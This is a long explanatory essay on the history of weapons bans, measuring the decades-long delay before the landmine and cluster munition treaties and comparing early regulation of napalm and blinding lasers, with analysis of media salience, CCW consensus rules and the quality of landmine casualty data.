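# Why some weapons bans arrive decades late, and what speeds them

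## How long did the landmine and cluster munition bans take, and how is the delay measured?

A weapons ban is a treaty in which states promise not to use a particular kind of weapon and, in most modern cases, not to make, stockpile or sell it. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a briefing from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, traces early bans on exploding bullets in 1868, expanding bullets in 1899 and the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which covers antipersonnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 deal with weapons that go on wounding people after a war has ended.

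Civilians lost limbs to landmines and cluster munitions for decades before either weapon was banned. Seven governments formally proposed a ban on antipersonnel cluster weapons in early 1974, thirty-four years before the cluster munition treaty. The delay, or lag, is the time from the first documented pattern of harm by a weapon to the adoption of a treaty prohibiting it. For cluster munitions, it can be nine years or sixty-five, depending on the starting date chosen. Anyone who wants the next ban to come sooner, whether on autonomous weapons or anything else, also needs to know which part of the delay was avoidable.

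### The two weapons

An antipersonnel mine explodes at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Because the victim sets it off, it harms farmers as well as soldiers, and it remains dangerous after a ceasefire. Armies frequently lose track of where they laid their mines. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the cluster munition treaty by a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, lists Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia among the countries that suffered most. A 1996 UN protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to explode at a person's approach. The word "primarily" mattered because it left room to argue that a given device had some other main purpose, and the Mine Ban Treaty dropped it.

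A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. One container may hold fewer than ten or many hundreds, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a survey of government policy by the campaigners' own research project. The American CBU-24, used in the Vietnam War, held about 650 submunitions, each with 300 steel balls in its casing, so a single bomb could throw close to 200,000 balls.

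The longer-lasting danger comes from submunitions that land without exploding. In a common design, a ribbon trails behind the falling submunition, steadying it and spinning to arm the fuse. If the ribbon catches in a tree, or the body hits the ground at an angle, the fuse may not fire. The submunition is then left armed, and takes less force to set off than most mines do. The failure rate is the share of submunitions that don't explode. *Cluster Munitions*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, cites an estimate of 10 to 40% in practice from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war.

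Two cases from Borrie show the scale of the harm from unexploded submunitions. One night in June 1943, German aircraft dropped about 1,000 submunitions on the English port of Grimsby, and 47 of the 61 deaths came after the raid. Between 1964 and 1973, the United States dropped more than 260 million on Laos. The Lao clearance programme assumes that 30% failed to explode, which would have left about 78 million. Unexploded submunitions killed or injured 47 more people there between 2021 and 2023.

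The 2008 treaty covers any conventional munition that disperses explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts flares, smoke and air-defence munitions, among others. Any other weapon is exempt only if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature.

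### Two legal rules and a procedure

International humanitarian law, the law of war, already limited both weapons before any treaty named them. Under the rule of distinction, according to the ICRC's casebook, an attacker may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An attack that cannot separate these from everyone else is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. A second rule, which also protects soldiers, forbids weapons whose nature is to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, a commentary on this rule, notes that states said they were relying partly on it when they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty.

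Both rules are so general that a government can accept them and still maintain that its own weapon, used carefully, breaks neither. A treaty that names the weapon prevents that argument. The seven states of 1974 (Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia) wanted a treaty rule for that reason. They held that antipersonnel cluster weapons tended to break both rules, because the fragments covered a large area evenly and left each victim with many small wounds.

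States usually negotiate such a rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework with general provisions, to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. It has five protocols so far. The convention had 128 states parties in November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

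The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames this rule for letting a few countries block its work on incendiary and autonomous weapons. Ebo's UN paper *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) instead treats the matter as a balance between progress and the legitimacy that comes with universal agreement.

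The convention's parties still decide by consensus, although a 1995 UN legal opinion held that they were free to choose another procedure. The convention requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as they adopted the convention itself, and in 1980 they adopted it without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, cites the opinion's finding that this set no rule for the future. The Dublin conference that agreed the cluster munition treaty in 2008 allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority, though it never needed to vote.

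### Four stages and a table of dates

The path to a ban can be divided into four stages. The first, harm to agenda, runs from the first documented pattern of injuries until someone puts a proposal before an international body. The second, agenda to negotiation, lasts until states open the talks that eventually succeed. The third, negotiation to text, ends when states adopt the treaty. The fourth, text to entry into force, ends when enough states have ratified the treaty for it to become binding. The delay as defined above covers the first three stages.

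The dates below draw on Borrie, the anniversary volume *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (UNODA, 2019), and *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018), which examines why rules emerged for some weapons and not others.

| Weapon | Early warnings and proposals | Start of the talks that succeeded | Text | In force | What the text does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | 1956 ICRC draft rules on delayed-action weapons; 1974 proposal by seven states; weak CCW protocol in 1980 | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | Full ban |
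| Cluster munitions | Concern in the 1960s; first proposal in early 1974 | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | Full ban, narrow exemptions |
| Napalm and other incendiaries | Press reports from the Korean War, 1950–53; 1956 ICRC draft rules | 1978 | October 1980 | 1983 | Limits on use |
| Blinding lasers | 1973 ICRC expert report, as a possible future weapon | 1995 | October 1995 | 1998 | Ban on use and transfer |

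The rows differ somewhat. The napalm protocol restricts where armies may use incendiaries but does not limit how many they may own. The delay for lasers has no starting point because states acted before any documented pattern of wartime blinding.

The delay of 41 years for mines, from 1956 to 1997, is a generous upper limit. The 1956 text, *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957), would have prohibited delayed-action weapons whose dangerous effects civilians were liable to feel, which could be read to include buried mines. But the next article would have required armies that use mines to chart their minefields and hand over the charts when the fighting stopped, so the drafters plainly expected mine warfare to continue.

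Both full bans took longer to ratify than to draft. The mine treaty entered into force about 17 months after it was adopted, and the cluster munition treaty 26 months after.

### Where thirty-four years went

The delay in banning cluster munitions can be measured fairly exactly. On 24 September 1974, the ICRC opened a conference in Lucerne, Switzerland, where government experts discussed the proposal to prohibit cluster warheads. The treaty text is dated 30 May 2008, 404 months (about 34 years) later. The Oslo Process, the series of conferences that wrote the treaty, began with a declaration by 46 states on 23 February 2007 and took about 15 months, a little under 4% of the whole period.

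The other 96% falls into three periods. The talks that led to the CCW in 1980 took about six years (18%) and produced nothing on cluster munitions. For the next 19 years (57%), governments did not negotiate about them at all. In December 1999 Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium at a CCW meeting, and for the next seven years (21%) the CCW parties dealt with explosive remnants of war in general. They agreed a protocol on that subject in 2003 but set no specific limits on cluster munitions. By Borrie's harsher count, cluster munitions were not under negotiation for the whole period after 1980, which he puts at 27 years.

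States adopted the Mine Ban Treaty 23 years after the Lucerne conference, and the successful talks took 11 months of that time, again about 4%.

Most of the delay therefore came between the issue reaching the agenda and the start of negotiations that could end in a ban. Drafting took little time by comparison. If the Oslo Process diplomats had worked twice as fast, they would have saved less than eight months out of 34 years. Reformers who want quicker bans should focus on what keeps a known problem from reaching such negotiations.

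It is less certain how far this conclusion holds. The 15-month process relied on earlier work, since the first draft followed the Mine Ban Treaty closely and aid organisations had spent years collecting evidence in the field. The participants were also willing. The 107 states that adopted the text did not include the United States, Russia or China, and nobody has shown that a treaty acceptable to those three could be agreed nearly as quickly. The 19 years of inactivity also don't prove that a ban was achievable in, say, 1985, because the 1970s attempt had already failed on its merits, or at least for political reasons.

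### What moves the figures

The 34 years depend on starting at Lucerne, and other dates have a reasonable claim.

| Start of the clock | Delay to May 2008 | Share taken by the Oslo Process |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943, Grimsby raid | 65 years | 2% |
| July 1973, newspaper warning about unexploded submunitions in Vietnam | 35 years | 4% |
| September 1974, Lucerne conference | 34 years | 4% |
| March 1999, start of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia | 9 years | 14% |

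Grimsby is the earliest well-documented case, but it was only one raid, and the British government tried hard to hide from the Germans how long the clearance had taken. It is easier to show a pattern in Indochina. In the newspaper warning, Earl Martin, an American who had worked with refugees there, wrote that Vietnamese farmers would be running into these bombs for generations. On a strict reading of the definition, the delay therefore starts in 1973, which is close enough to Lucerne that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

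The delay is harder still to measure because the main objection to cluster munitions changed. Diplomats in the 1970s objected mainly to the wide spread of fragments and the multiple wounds they caused, and paid less attention to the unexploded submunitions left in the ground. According to the Monitor, proponents of that first ban did not know these would still be killing people four decades later. Much of the evidence on unexploded submunitions that drove the 2008 treaty came later, some of it from a 1997 survey that found explosive remnants in a quarter of the villages in Laos. Counting from 1974, which gives a delay of 34 years, still seems better, because the ban on use under discussion that year would have prevented both kinds of injury. Readers who see the treaty as a response to the later evidence may prefer to count from the late 1990s.

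The end date of the delay also depends on what counts as a ban. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not ban its possession until 1993. If a restriction is enough, the delay for landmines ends with the weak protocol of 1980, though most people who worked on the later treaty would consider that absurd.

The table is also biased in which weapons it includes. Rosert lists seven kinds that governments had proposed restricting by the time the CCW negotiations opened in 1978. Three of them received a protocol in 1980: mines, incendiaries, and weapons that wound with fragments invisible to X-rays. Cluster munitions did not get a treaty until 2008. The other three still have no treaty of their own: flechettes (small steel darts released in large numbers), fuel-air explosives (which ignite a cloud of fuel over the target), and certain small-calibre bullets. These were serious proposals,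 and United Nations records of the 1979 preparatory conference include a draft on fuel-air explosives from Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland, and a working paper on small-calibre weapons from Mexico, Sweden and Zaire.

Counted from 1974, the full bans on mines and cluster munitions took 23 and 34 years, an average of 28.5. This average makes bans look faster than they are because it leaves out unfinished cases. The same 1974 paper also proposed a rule on flechettes, which has still not been adopted after 52 years and shows no sign of being adopted soon.

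A short delay can also mislead. States quickly agreed to the protocol on invisible fragments because no army had to give anything up. One contemporary critic called the protocol's target a "weapon myth". The bomb that had caused the alarm contained plastic but wounded people with steel, so the protocol did not cover it.

The same bias undermines explanations of why bans happen. Even if every successful ban had a strong campaign and good casualty figures behind it, that would prove little unless the weapons that escaped regulation lacked them, which a list of successes can't show. Rosert avoids this problem by comparing napalm with cluster munitions between 1945 and 1980, when the same diplomats discussed both weapons in the same meetings but wrote a rule only for napalm.

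## Why were napalm and blinding lasers regulated before cluster munitions?

In October 1980 governments agreed to limit the use of napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns, but set no limits on cluster munitions. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which had injured hardly anyone. By then, cluster munitions had been killing people in Laos for three decades, but they did not get their own treaty until 2008.

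Public attention is the best explanation so far for why napalm was regulated before cluster munitions. It explains the ban on blinding lasers poorly, since they never faced a mass protest movement. It seems to have mattered more that no army yet depended on blinding lasers and that the ban's wording left nearly all other military lasers unrestricted.

### A matched pair

Rosert chose napalm and cluster munitions because they were alike in most of the ways that might explain a ban. Napalm burns through skin into nerve and muscle, and cluster munitions drive fragments deep into the body. Both kill a large share of the people they hit and disfigure many of the rest. American forces used both heavily in Vietnam. Political scientists call this a most-similar design, in which the features two cases share cannot explain why their outcomes differ.

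The rule on napalm was modest, but it was more than cluster munitions got. Protocol III of the CCW forbids the use of incendiary weapons against civilians, restricts their use against military targets located among civilians, and protects forests unless they conceal military objectives. Armies may still use napalm against enemy soldiers, according to Universität Hamburg's *Forschungsprojekte*, an account of Rosert's research projects.

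To measure salience, the amount of attention an issue receives, Rosert searched *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1 January 1945 to 10 October 1980, the day states adopted the CCW. She collected all 2,887 articles containing "napalm", "cluster bomb", "fragmentation bomb" or two similar terms. She added 251 meeting records from the UN General Assembly, ICRC conferences and the CCW negotiations. She then sorted passages by content, such as protests, accusations against governments or descriptions of wounds, and went through the whole set twice.

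| What Rosert counted, 1945–80 | Cluster munitions | Napalm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the two newspapers | 445 | 3,245 | 7.3 |
| Mobilisation: protests, public appeals and similar events in the press | 49 | 690 | 14 |
| Shaming: press statements blaming a user, maker or seller | 89 | 734 | 8 |
| Passages in General Assembly debates | 14 | 288 | 20.6 |
| Passages in ICRC conferences | 81 | 312 | 3.9 |
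| Passages in the CCW negotiations | 35 | 174 | 5 |

The General Assembly ratio is the most striking but the least reliable, since it rests on only 14 passages about cluster munitions. Six more passages would have lowered the ratio to about 14. The search terms may also favour napalm, which had a single name. Diplomats of the time wrote of "anti-personnel fragmentation weapons", and the newspaper search would have missed articles that used that term. Still, missing synonyms are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Rarity is also an unlikely explanation, given how many submunitions fell on Laos alone.

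### From press coverage to a rule

Rosert argues that publicity often comes before campaigners get involved and determines what they take up. Most accounts of weapons bans instead begin with campaigners creating the publicity.

Her account of napalm begins in Korea. Daily United Nations communiqués listed it among the weapons in use, and the newspapers repeated this without comment. About a year passed before anyone in either paper blamed those using it, and almost two before people began to organise. They were prompted by a *Guardian* article of March 1952 that described in detail a person struck by napalm. Until then, readers had seen the word every day without knowing what the weapon did. Letters followed, as did condemnations from the Archbishop of York and the Women's Liberal Federation.

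Coverage faded when the war ended, but Rosert thinks it had a lasting effect. She borrows from media research the idea that an issue takes off only after attention to it passes a threshold. Attention then generates more attention, and an issue that has been prominent once is easier to revive. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell criticised the American use of napalm in a letter to *The New York Times*. Coverage rose steeply after the United States officially entered the Vietnam War in 1965, and between 1967 and 1970 the papers mentioned napalm more in connection with protests than with fighting. They carried 151 passages blaming Dow Chemical, which made napalm, and eight blaming Honeywell, which made cluster munitions.

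The link from Korea to Vietnam is the weakest step in this chain. Articles from the 1960s hardly ever mentioned napalm in Korea. Rosert concedes that nobody can observe the link directly, and she infers it from how easily the subject came back.

Cluster munitions never got enough press coverage to reach the threshold. They received some in 1945, before napalm did, but after years of city bombing one more kind of bomb did not stand out. During the Vietnam War, routine war reporting rarely mentioned them. Newspapers never linked them to the anti-war marches, although a few articles covered protests against Honeywell, which made them. They got the most coverage in 1978, when Israel used American-supplied cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon, but no further events kept the scandal in the news.

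People could also picture napalm's injuries more easily. The documents connect napalm with fire 430 times and with fear 78 times. They connect cluster munitions with fear twice. They mention specific injuries or effects 403 times for napalm and 21 times for cluster munitions, for which the usual words were "anti-personnel" and "fragments". Diplomats discussed cluster munitions much less, but when they did, they condemned them nearly as often. 71% of their evaluative statements about cluster munitions were hostile, compared with 80% for napalm. Rosert treats the wording and the amount of attention as complementary causes, which seems right, but it means we can't tell from her numbers how much of napalm's lead came from the press and how much from a universal dread of burning.

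Attention then affected which weapons the gatekeepers chose. Gatekeepers are established organisations that lead others to take up an issue by adopting it themselves, and Rosert identifies two in this period, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC. In 1970 Secretary-General U Thant called for limits on napalm alongside weapons of mass destruction, and in 1972 he issued a report on napalm and other incendiaries. The General Assembly devoted a resolution to incendiary weapons in each of the next three years. Cluster munitions first appeared in one of these resolutions in December 1976, as one item in a list.

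The ICRC was more systematic. After the Vietnam War had drawn some attention to cluster munitions, it asked government experts to consider both them and napalm. But its 1973 report on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering dealt mostly with napalm, according to *Banning Evil*, an article on how the cluster munition ban came about.

By the time states were negotiating, the press had lost interest. Rosert found only two articles about the 1978–80 CCW talks, both reporting that the conference was over. Delegates rarely shamed one another either, but they did feel watched when discussing incendiary weapons. In the ICRC and CCW meetings, speakers appealed to public opinion 21 times when discussing incendiary weapons and never when discussing cluster munitions. They cited the Secretary-General or the General Assembly 49 times for incendiaries and twice for cluster munitions. This is probably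 the best evidence in the study, because the diplomats themselves referred to the pressure, years after the marches had stopped.

States agreed on Protocol III in the last days of the conference. The United States had been reluctant, and the Soviet Union would consent only if the United States did, but both eventually agreed. *The Guardian* attributed the concession to shame, while Rosert credits the lingering influence of the Vietnam protests and the persistence of the states that wanted a rule. That influence faded too soon to help with ratification. Only 115 states had joined the protocol by April 2018, and Rosert reports that Human Rights Watch has counted at least 16 conflicts since 1980 in which incendiary weapons were used.

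### How the sponsors let cluster munitions drop

In 1974, seven states led by Sweden proposed banning both napalm and cluster munitions. At the Lucerne conference that year, delegates spoke about napalm 5.8 times as much as about cluster munitions, but in 1975 the ratio fell to 2.6. No burst of publicity preceded this change, so a few committed governments could evidently draw attention to an obscure issue by themselves for a while.

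At Lugano in 1976, the cluster munition proposal met resistance, and the discussion moved towards weapons on which agreement looked more likely. Attention to napalm grew by more than half compared with 1975, while attention to cluster munitions fell slightly, bringing the ratio of napalm to cluster munition attention back up to 4.4. A majority came to accept that incendiaries, landmines and undetectable fragments needed restrictions, but did not include cluster munitions.

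When the CCW's preparatory conference opened in 1978, the group had lost Norway but gained seven new members, among them Austria, Ghana and Venezuela. It still demanded a ban on incendiary weapons, but only Mexico kept pressing for one on cluster munitions. Mexico proposed a draft clause banning them and an outline treaty with room for a protocol on them. The conference set up no working group on cluster munitions and sent no draft protocol on them to the main negotiations in 1979, where delegates were busy with disputed details of the texts they already had.

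Sweden and its partners may have lacked the nerve to insist on regulating both weapons, or they may have judged correctly that insisting would leave both unregulated. Nobody tried it, so the records can't show whether it would have failed.

### Can a rule on one weapon protect another?

Rosert's second explanation for the long delay is that norms, or shared standards of what states should not do, can have permissive effects. She argues in *Die Nicht-Entstehung internationaler Normen* (Rosert, 2019) that condemning one practice can make room for another. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary from HSFK, the Frankfurt peace institute where she did the work, traces the idea to Nina Tannenwald, who studies the nuclear weapons taboo. Rosert's *Effects of international norms* classes such effects as unintended consequences of prohibitions.

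Universität Hamburg's account describes three ways in which action against one weapon can hold back regulation of another. Concern about one weapon may use up the attention available for others. The stigma on one weapon may make its alternatives look acceptable by comparison. Giving up one weapon may also make it possible to use another, as when an air force that has renounced napalm drops cluster bombs on the same target. Rosert contends that cluster munitions lost out in this way twice, first to napalm in the 1970s and then to landmines in the 1990s. Campaigners had considered a joint campaign against mines and cluster munitions in the early 1990s.

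The figures from Lugano fit well with the idea that the weapons competed for attention. Napalm gained ground and cluster munitions lost it at the same meeting in the same year, and by 1979 delegates had no capacity left for proposals that had already been dropped. But the campaign against napalm also helped the effort to restrict cluster munitions. Anger about Vietnam spread to both weapons, though much more weakly to cluster munitions, and without it the seven states might never have put cluster munitions on the agenda. Landmines likewise competed for attention, but the landmine ban later provided the model for the 2008 cluster munition treaty. It is therefore hard to say whether efforts to restrict cluster munitions would have gone better without the napalm campaign.

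Counts of newspaper and conference passages can't show that the stigma on napalm made cluster munitions seem more acceptable, or that militaries substituted one for the other. Showing the first would take a diplomat who defended cluster munitions as the decent alternative to napalm, and showing the second would take an air force that replaced napalm with cluster munitions because of the new rule.

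### The rival explanations

States adopted a protocol on incendiary weapons even though opponents of a rule insisted during the negotiations that incendiaries were a military necessity and produced studies showing that they outperformed other weapons. Rosert therefore rejects the explanation that napalm was regulated simply because governments no longer needed it.

That shows napalm was not obsolete, but not that armies valued napalm and cluster munitions equally. The resistance at Lugano may mean that the major military powers cared more about keeping cluster munitions. If so, delegates would have turned to napalm even if no newspaper had mentioned it. Competition for attention and a difference in military value predict the same events in 1976, and two cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

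Protocol III also required armies to give up less than a ban on cluster munitions would have. The ban would have taken away a weapon, while the protocol mostly forbade them to burn civilians, whom the law of war already protected. A similarly mild rule on cluster munitions might have passed, but no one brought one to the main conference.

Napalm and cluster munitions were discussed at the same meetings, so the forum cannot explain why only napalm got a rule. It may well explain why that rule was weak, because the final text needed the consent of the United States and the Soviet Union.

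Publicity is not always necessary either. Governments also adopted protocols on landmines and undetectable fragments in 1980, and Rosert did not count the coverage of either. She limits her claim to rules that governments are likely to resist and that raise mainly ethical questions. The protocol on fragments falls outside that limit because armies gave up nothing by accepting it. Landmines are harder to exclude, since armies certainly used them.

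Publicity seems to have made it embarrassing for governments to leave the talks without a rule on napalm, but military interests then kept the rule narrow. Attention therefore mattered a lot, though less than the ratios in the table suggest. Governments faced no such embarrassment over cluster munitions, so the sponsors of a rule could drop it with almost no political damage.

### Blinding lasers

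Armies became interested in lasers in the mid-1960s for measuring distances, guiding munitions and training. Rosert and Sauer (2020) report in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that about thirty countries pursued this interest over the following decades. A strong enough beam can also destroy a tank's optical sensors and its crew's eyes, silently, from a great distance and at the speed of light.

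Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, a trade press report. The proposal failed; diplomats considered lasers future weapons, while napalm was already burning people. In 1986, when the technology was much closer to use, Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference, this time treating blinding lasers as a separate subject.

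The main obstacle to banning blinding lasers was legal as well as military. Human Rights Watch reported that in 1988 lawyers for the US armed forces concluded that using a laser against people was lawful and would not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, even if it permanently blinded the victim. Their conclusion rested on the common argument that it is better for a soldier to be blinded than killed.

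The ICRC took up blinding lasers in 1989 and answered that argument mainly with expert evidence. At four meetings it held between 1989 and 1991, specialists examined the weapons' technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. Sight supplies 80 to 90% of a person's sensory stimulation. Damage from such a laser would be sudden, surgeons could not repair it, and no prosthesis could compensate for it. The ICRC expected victims to suffer shock, depression and isolation, and the experts backed a ban.

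These meetings helped make the case for a ban, as casualty figures do for other weapons. They could do this because the injury was familiar, even though the weapon was new. Every society has blind people, and gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War, so anyone could imagine the result without seeing a victim.

Blinding lasers received publicity late, and less of it than mines did. Rosert and Sauer credit Human Rights Watch with drawing attention to them by presenting blinding as a human rights issue, and groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility declared their support.

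The United States changed sides in the last weeks before states adopted the ban on blinding lasers. On 31 August 1995 it approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that, by the Army's description, could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. The next day, according to Human Rights Watch, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed long-standing policy and declared blinding unacceptable as a method of warfare. States adopted the ban, Protocol IV, on 13 October (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). Rosert and Sauer describe the United States as a leading supporter by the end.

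It is less clear why Washington changed its position. After years of persuasion, the ICRC had built a general consensus among governments, and Human Rights Watch had documented the American programmes in embarrassing detail. Washington may also have feared other countries' lasers. Eight countries reportedly had programmes, and an exhibitor at an arms fair in the Philippines was advertising a laser's ability to injure eyesight. If a government expects its rivals to buy a weapon soon, it has some reason to join them in giving it up.

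### The narrow wording

France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently, so that the rule would not cover accidental injuries. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting.

ICRC's *Laser weapons* explains that the final text covers lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol bans using or transferring such weapons, but not making or owning them. Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack sensors remain legal, even if they accidentally blind someone.

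The wording required very little change to any country's existing forces. It may not even have required the United States to give up its legal theory. *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a reader's letter in Military & Aerospace Electronics about a March 1997 article, maintained that the 1988 opinion was still American policy. That is one correspondent's view, and it is hard to reconcile with Perry's statement.

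The drawback of such wording is that a violation depends on what the designer intended. Rahmi, Danial and Susanti examine how far the protocol covers China's LY-1 laser weapon, given its technical characteristics. A powerful laser built to disable equipment can raise that question even if no one meant it to blind people.

### What a ban in advance needs

The protocol banning blinding lasers came into force in July 1998. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. That is nearly true, but "before widespread use" would be safer. In 1991 an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert lost the sight of one eye after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy,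 1995) reported that the ICRC considered him one of the first known victims. Rosert and Sauer also mention some earlier battlefield use.

The conference that adopted the laser protocol also provides a comparison that Rosert's study of the 1970s lacks. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the conference's main tasks were to strengthen the rules on landmines and consider a protocol on lasers. Nearly 70 NGOs followed the proceedings, and media campaigns against mines were running at the time. The same consensus rule applied to both weapons, and delegates finished only the work on lasers, even though mines had far more victims and publicity.

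Armies had less to give up under a ban on blinding lasers than under a ban on mines, which they had relied on for generations. No country was thought to have put blinding lasers into full production or fielded them in significant numbers, so there were no large stocks to destroy and no units trained to depend on them. This lack of existing stocks and reliance seems to be the most important condition for banning a weapon in advance, at least where every state holds a veto.

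It can't have been enough by itself, because it was just as true in 1973, and blindness was just as horrifying then. By 1995 the weapon had become credible. The ICRC believed it had been on the verge of large-scale production. Sponsors of an advance ban have to act after a weapon becomes credible but before armies have invested heavily in it. They also need a definition that separates the unwanted use from the useful ones, and in a consensus forum they need the strongest opponent to give way.

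One success cannot establish that all of these factors are necessary. Most of them came together between 1986 and 1995, along with the end of the Cold War, and there is no set of failed attempts at similar bans for comparison. The ICRC counts only two cases in 127 years. How much the protocol prevented is also uncertain, since some armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers anyway, though the timing of the American prototypes suggests that at least one army was still interested.

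The ban on blinding lasers took 22 years from Sweden's first proposal to the adopted text, almost as long as the landmine ban, which took 23 years counted from 1974. The laser ban arrived before the harm because Sweden raised the matter early and armies spent two decades developing the weapon without fielding it in numbers. A weapon that went from laboratory to battlefield in three or four years would not give governments that much time.

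## What did casualty data do for the landmine ban, and how accurate was it?

Armies increasingly used antipersonnel mines from the First World War onwards, but almost nobody counted the people injured by mines until about 1990. After that, doctors did most of the counting. Their evidence was strong on the injuries mines cause and reasonably good on how mines affect villages. The worldwide totals that officials and campaigners quoted were much less reliable, and the best-known total was probably too high by tens of millions.

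Rough casualty figures were enough for the ban, because the argument for it hardly depended on the totals. Errors in the figures did more harm in the clearance programmes, which needed to know which fields were dangerous.

### Surgeons and log books

Some of the earliest figures came from Red Cross operating theatres. *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (Coupland and Korver, 1991) reviewed 757 patients at two hospitals for the war-wounded and sorted their injuries into three patterns. People who had stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg in the blast, and they always needed an amputation and required the most blood and surgical time. Those caught near a fragmentation mine had scattered wounds and a better chance of keeping their limbs. Those who had picked up a mine had severe hand injuries and injured faces. According to *Antipersonnel mines* (Coupland, 1997), doctors had until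 then regarded mine injuries as no different from other war wounds.

The ICRC started a database of its war-wounded patients in July 1990. *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) reports data on 3,264 people injured by mines in the conflicts in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. Surgeons had amputated one or both legs of 43% of them. The paper classed 32% as noncombatants based only on age and sex, counting women, boys under 16 and men over 50. A 30-year-old male farmer would have been counted as a possible soldier, so 32% is probably a minimum.

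A hospital database also leaves out victims who never reach a hospital. Coupland and Russbach guessed that ICRC hospitals admitted fewer than 10% of Afghan mine victims. In *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, a 1997 ICRC booklet, Coupland reported that only a quarter of those who reached ICRC hospitals arrived within six hours of the explosion, and 15% had travelled for more than three days.

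Some of this evidence could have appeared much earlier with little extra effort. Military surgeons published papers on landmine wounds in Thailand in 1981, but they wrote about the injured as combat casualties. Coupland and Russbach thought the world might have recognised the humanitarian problem sooner if military doctors had raised it outside a military context.

The best-known early figure came from Cambodia, where a small team concluded that one Cambodian in 236 had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital. Asia Watch, a branch of Human Rights Watch, and the American group Physicians for Human Rights sent the team there for six weeks in March 1991. One member, the orthopaedic surgeon and epidemiologist James Cobey, recalled in Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet* going through about two years of surgical log books at government, charity and Red Cross hospitals. The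 team then scaled up the results using estimates of how many hospitals and people the country had.

Their report also put the number of amputees at 30,000 inside Cambodia and another 5,000 to 6,000 in camps on the Thai border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dangerous Ground* (1992). The famous ratio of one in 236 was probably calculated from this total, since 36,000 is one in 236 of 8.5 million people, roughly the population at the time. If so, the ratio leaves out the dead and survivors who kept their limbs. The report estimated that at least 6,000 Cambodians lost limbs to mines in 1990 alone and that almost as many bled to death.

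Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991) looked at the law as well as the wounded, and concluded that the 1980 CCW protocol on mines had failed to protect civilians. Kenneth Roth, then the organisation's deputy director, told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped to show mines were as inherently indiscriminate as chemical and biological weapons. For that purpose, the share of civilians among the victims mattered more than the total number of victims.

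### Surveys in the villages

Two studies published in 1995 used household surveys to find victims. Ascherio, Biellik and colleagues (1995), in *Deaths and injuries caused by landmines in Mozambique*, surveyed Manica province and the sub-district of Metuchira in March 1994. They found 8.1 mine casualties per 1,000 living people in Manica and 16.7 in Metuchira, several times what hospital data suggested. Of these casualties, 48% had died, compared with about 4% of mine patients in ICRC hospitals. Most of the difference must come from people who died before they could reach a surgeon.

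The larger study, *Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995), surveyed 32,904 households in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique between May 1994 and March 1995. The researchers gave every household nearly the same questionnaire, held discussion groups with survivors, and asked local informants about farming and prices. About 6% of households reported a victim. Of the 2,100 victims, a third had died in the blast and a tenth were under 15. In Cambodia, 61% had gone into debt to pay for treatment.

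This survey was the best evidence available on daily life among mines, but it had clear limits. In Afghanistan, the teams surveyed sites only in provinces they could easily reach. Fighting continued in Bosnia, where one team was detained for three days while the community it was surveying was expelled. Andersson and colleagues acknowledged that the people they interviewed might have exaggerated. Excluding Bosnia, they found 195 incidents in 1980–83 and 610 in 1990–93. Some of that rise may be due to earlier accidents going unreported, because people forget them and whole families move away.

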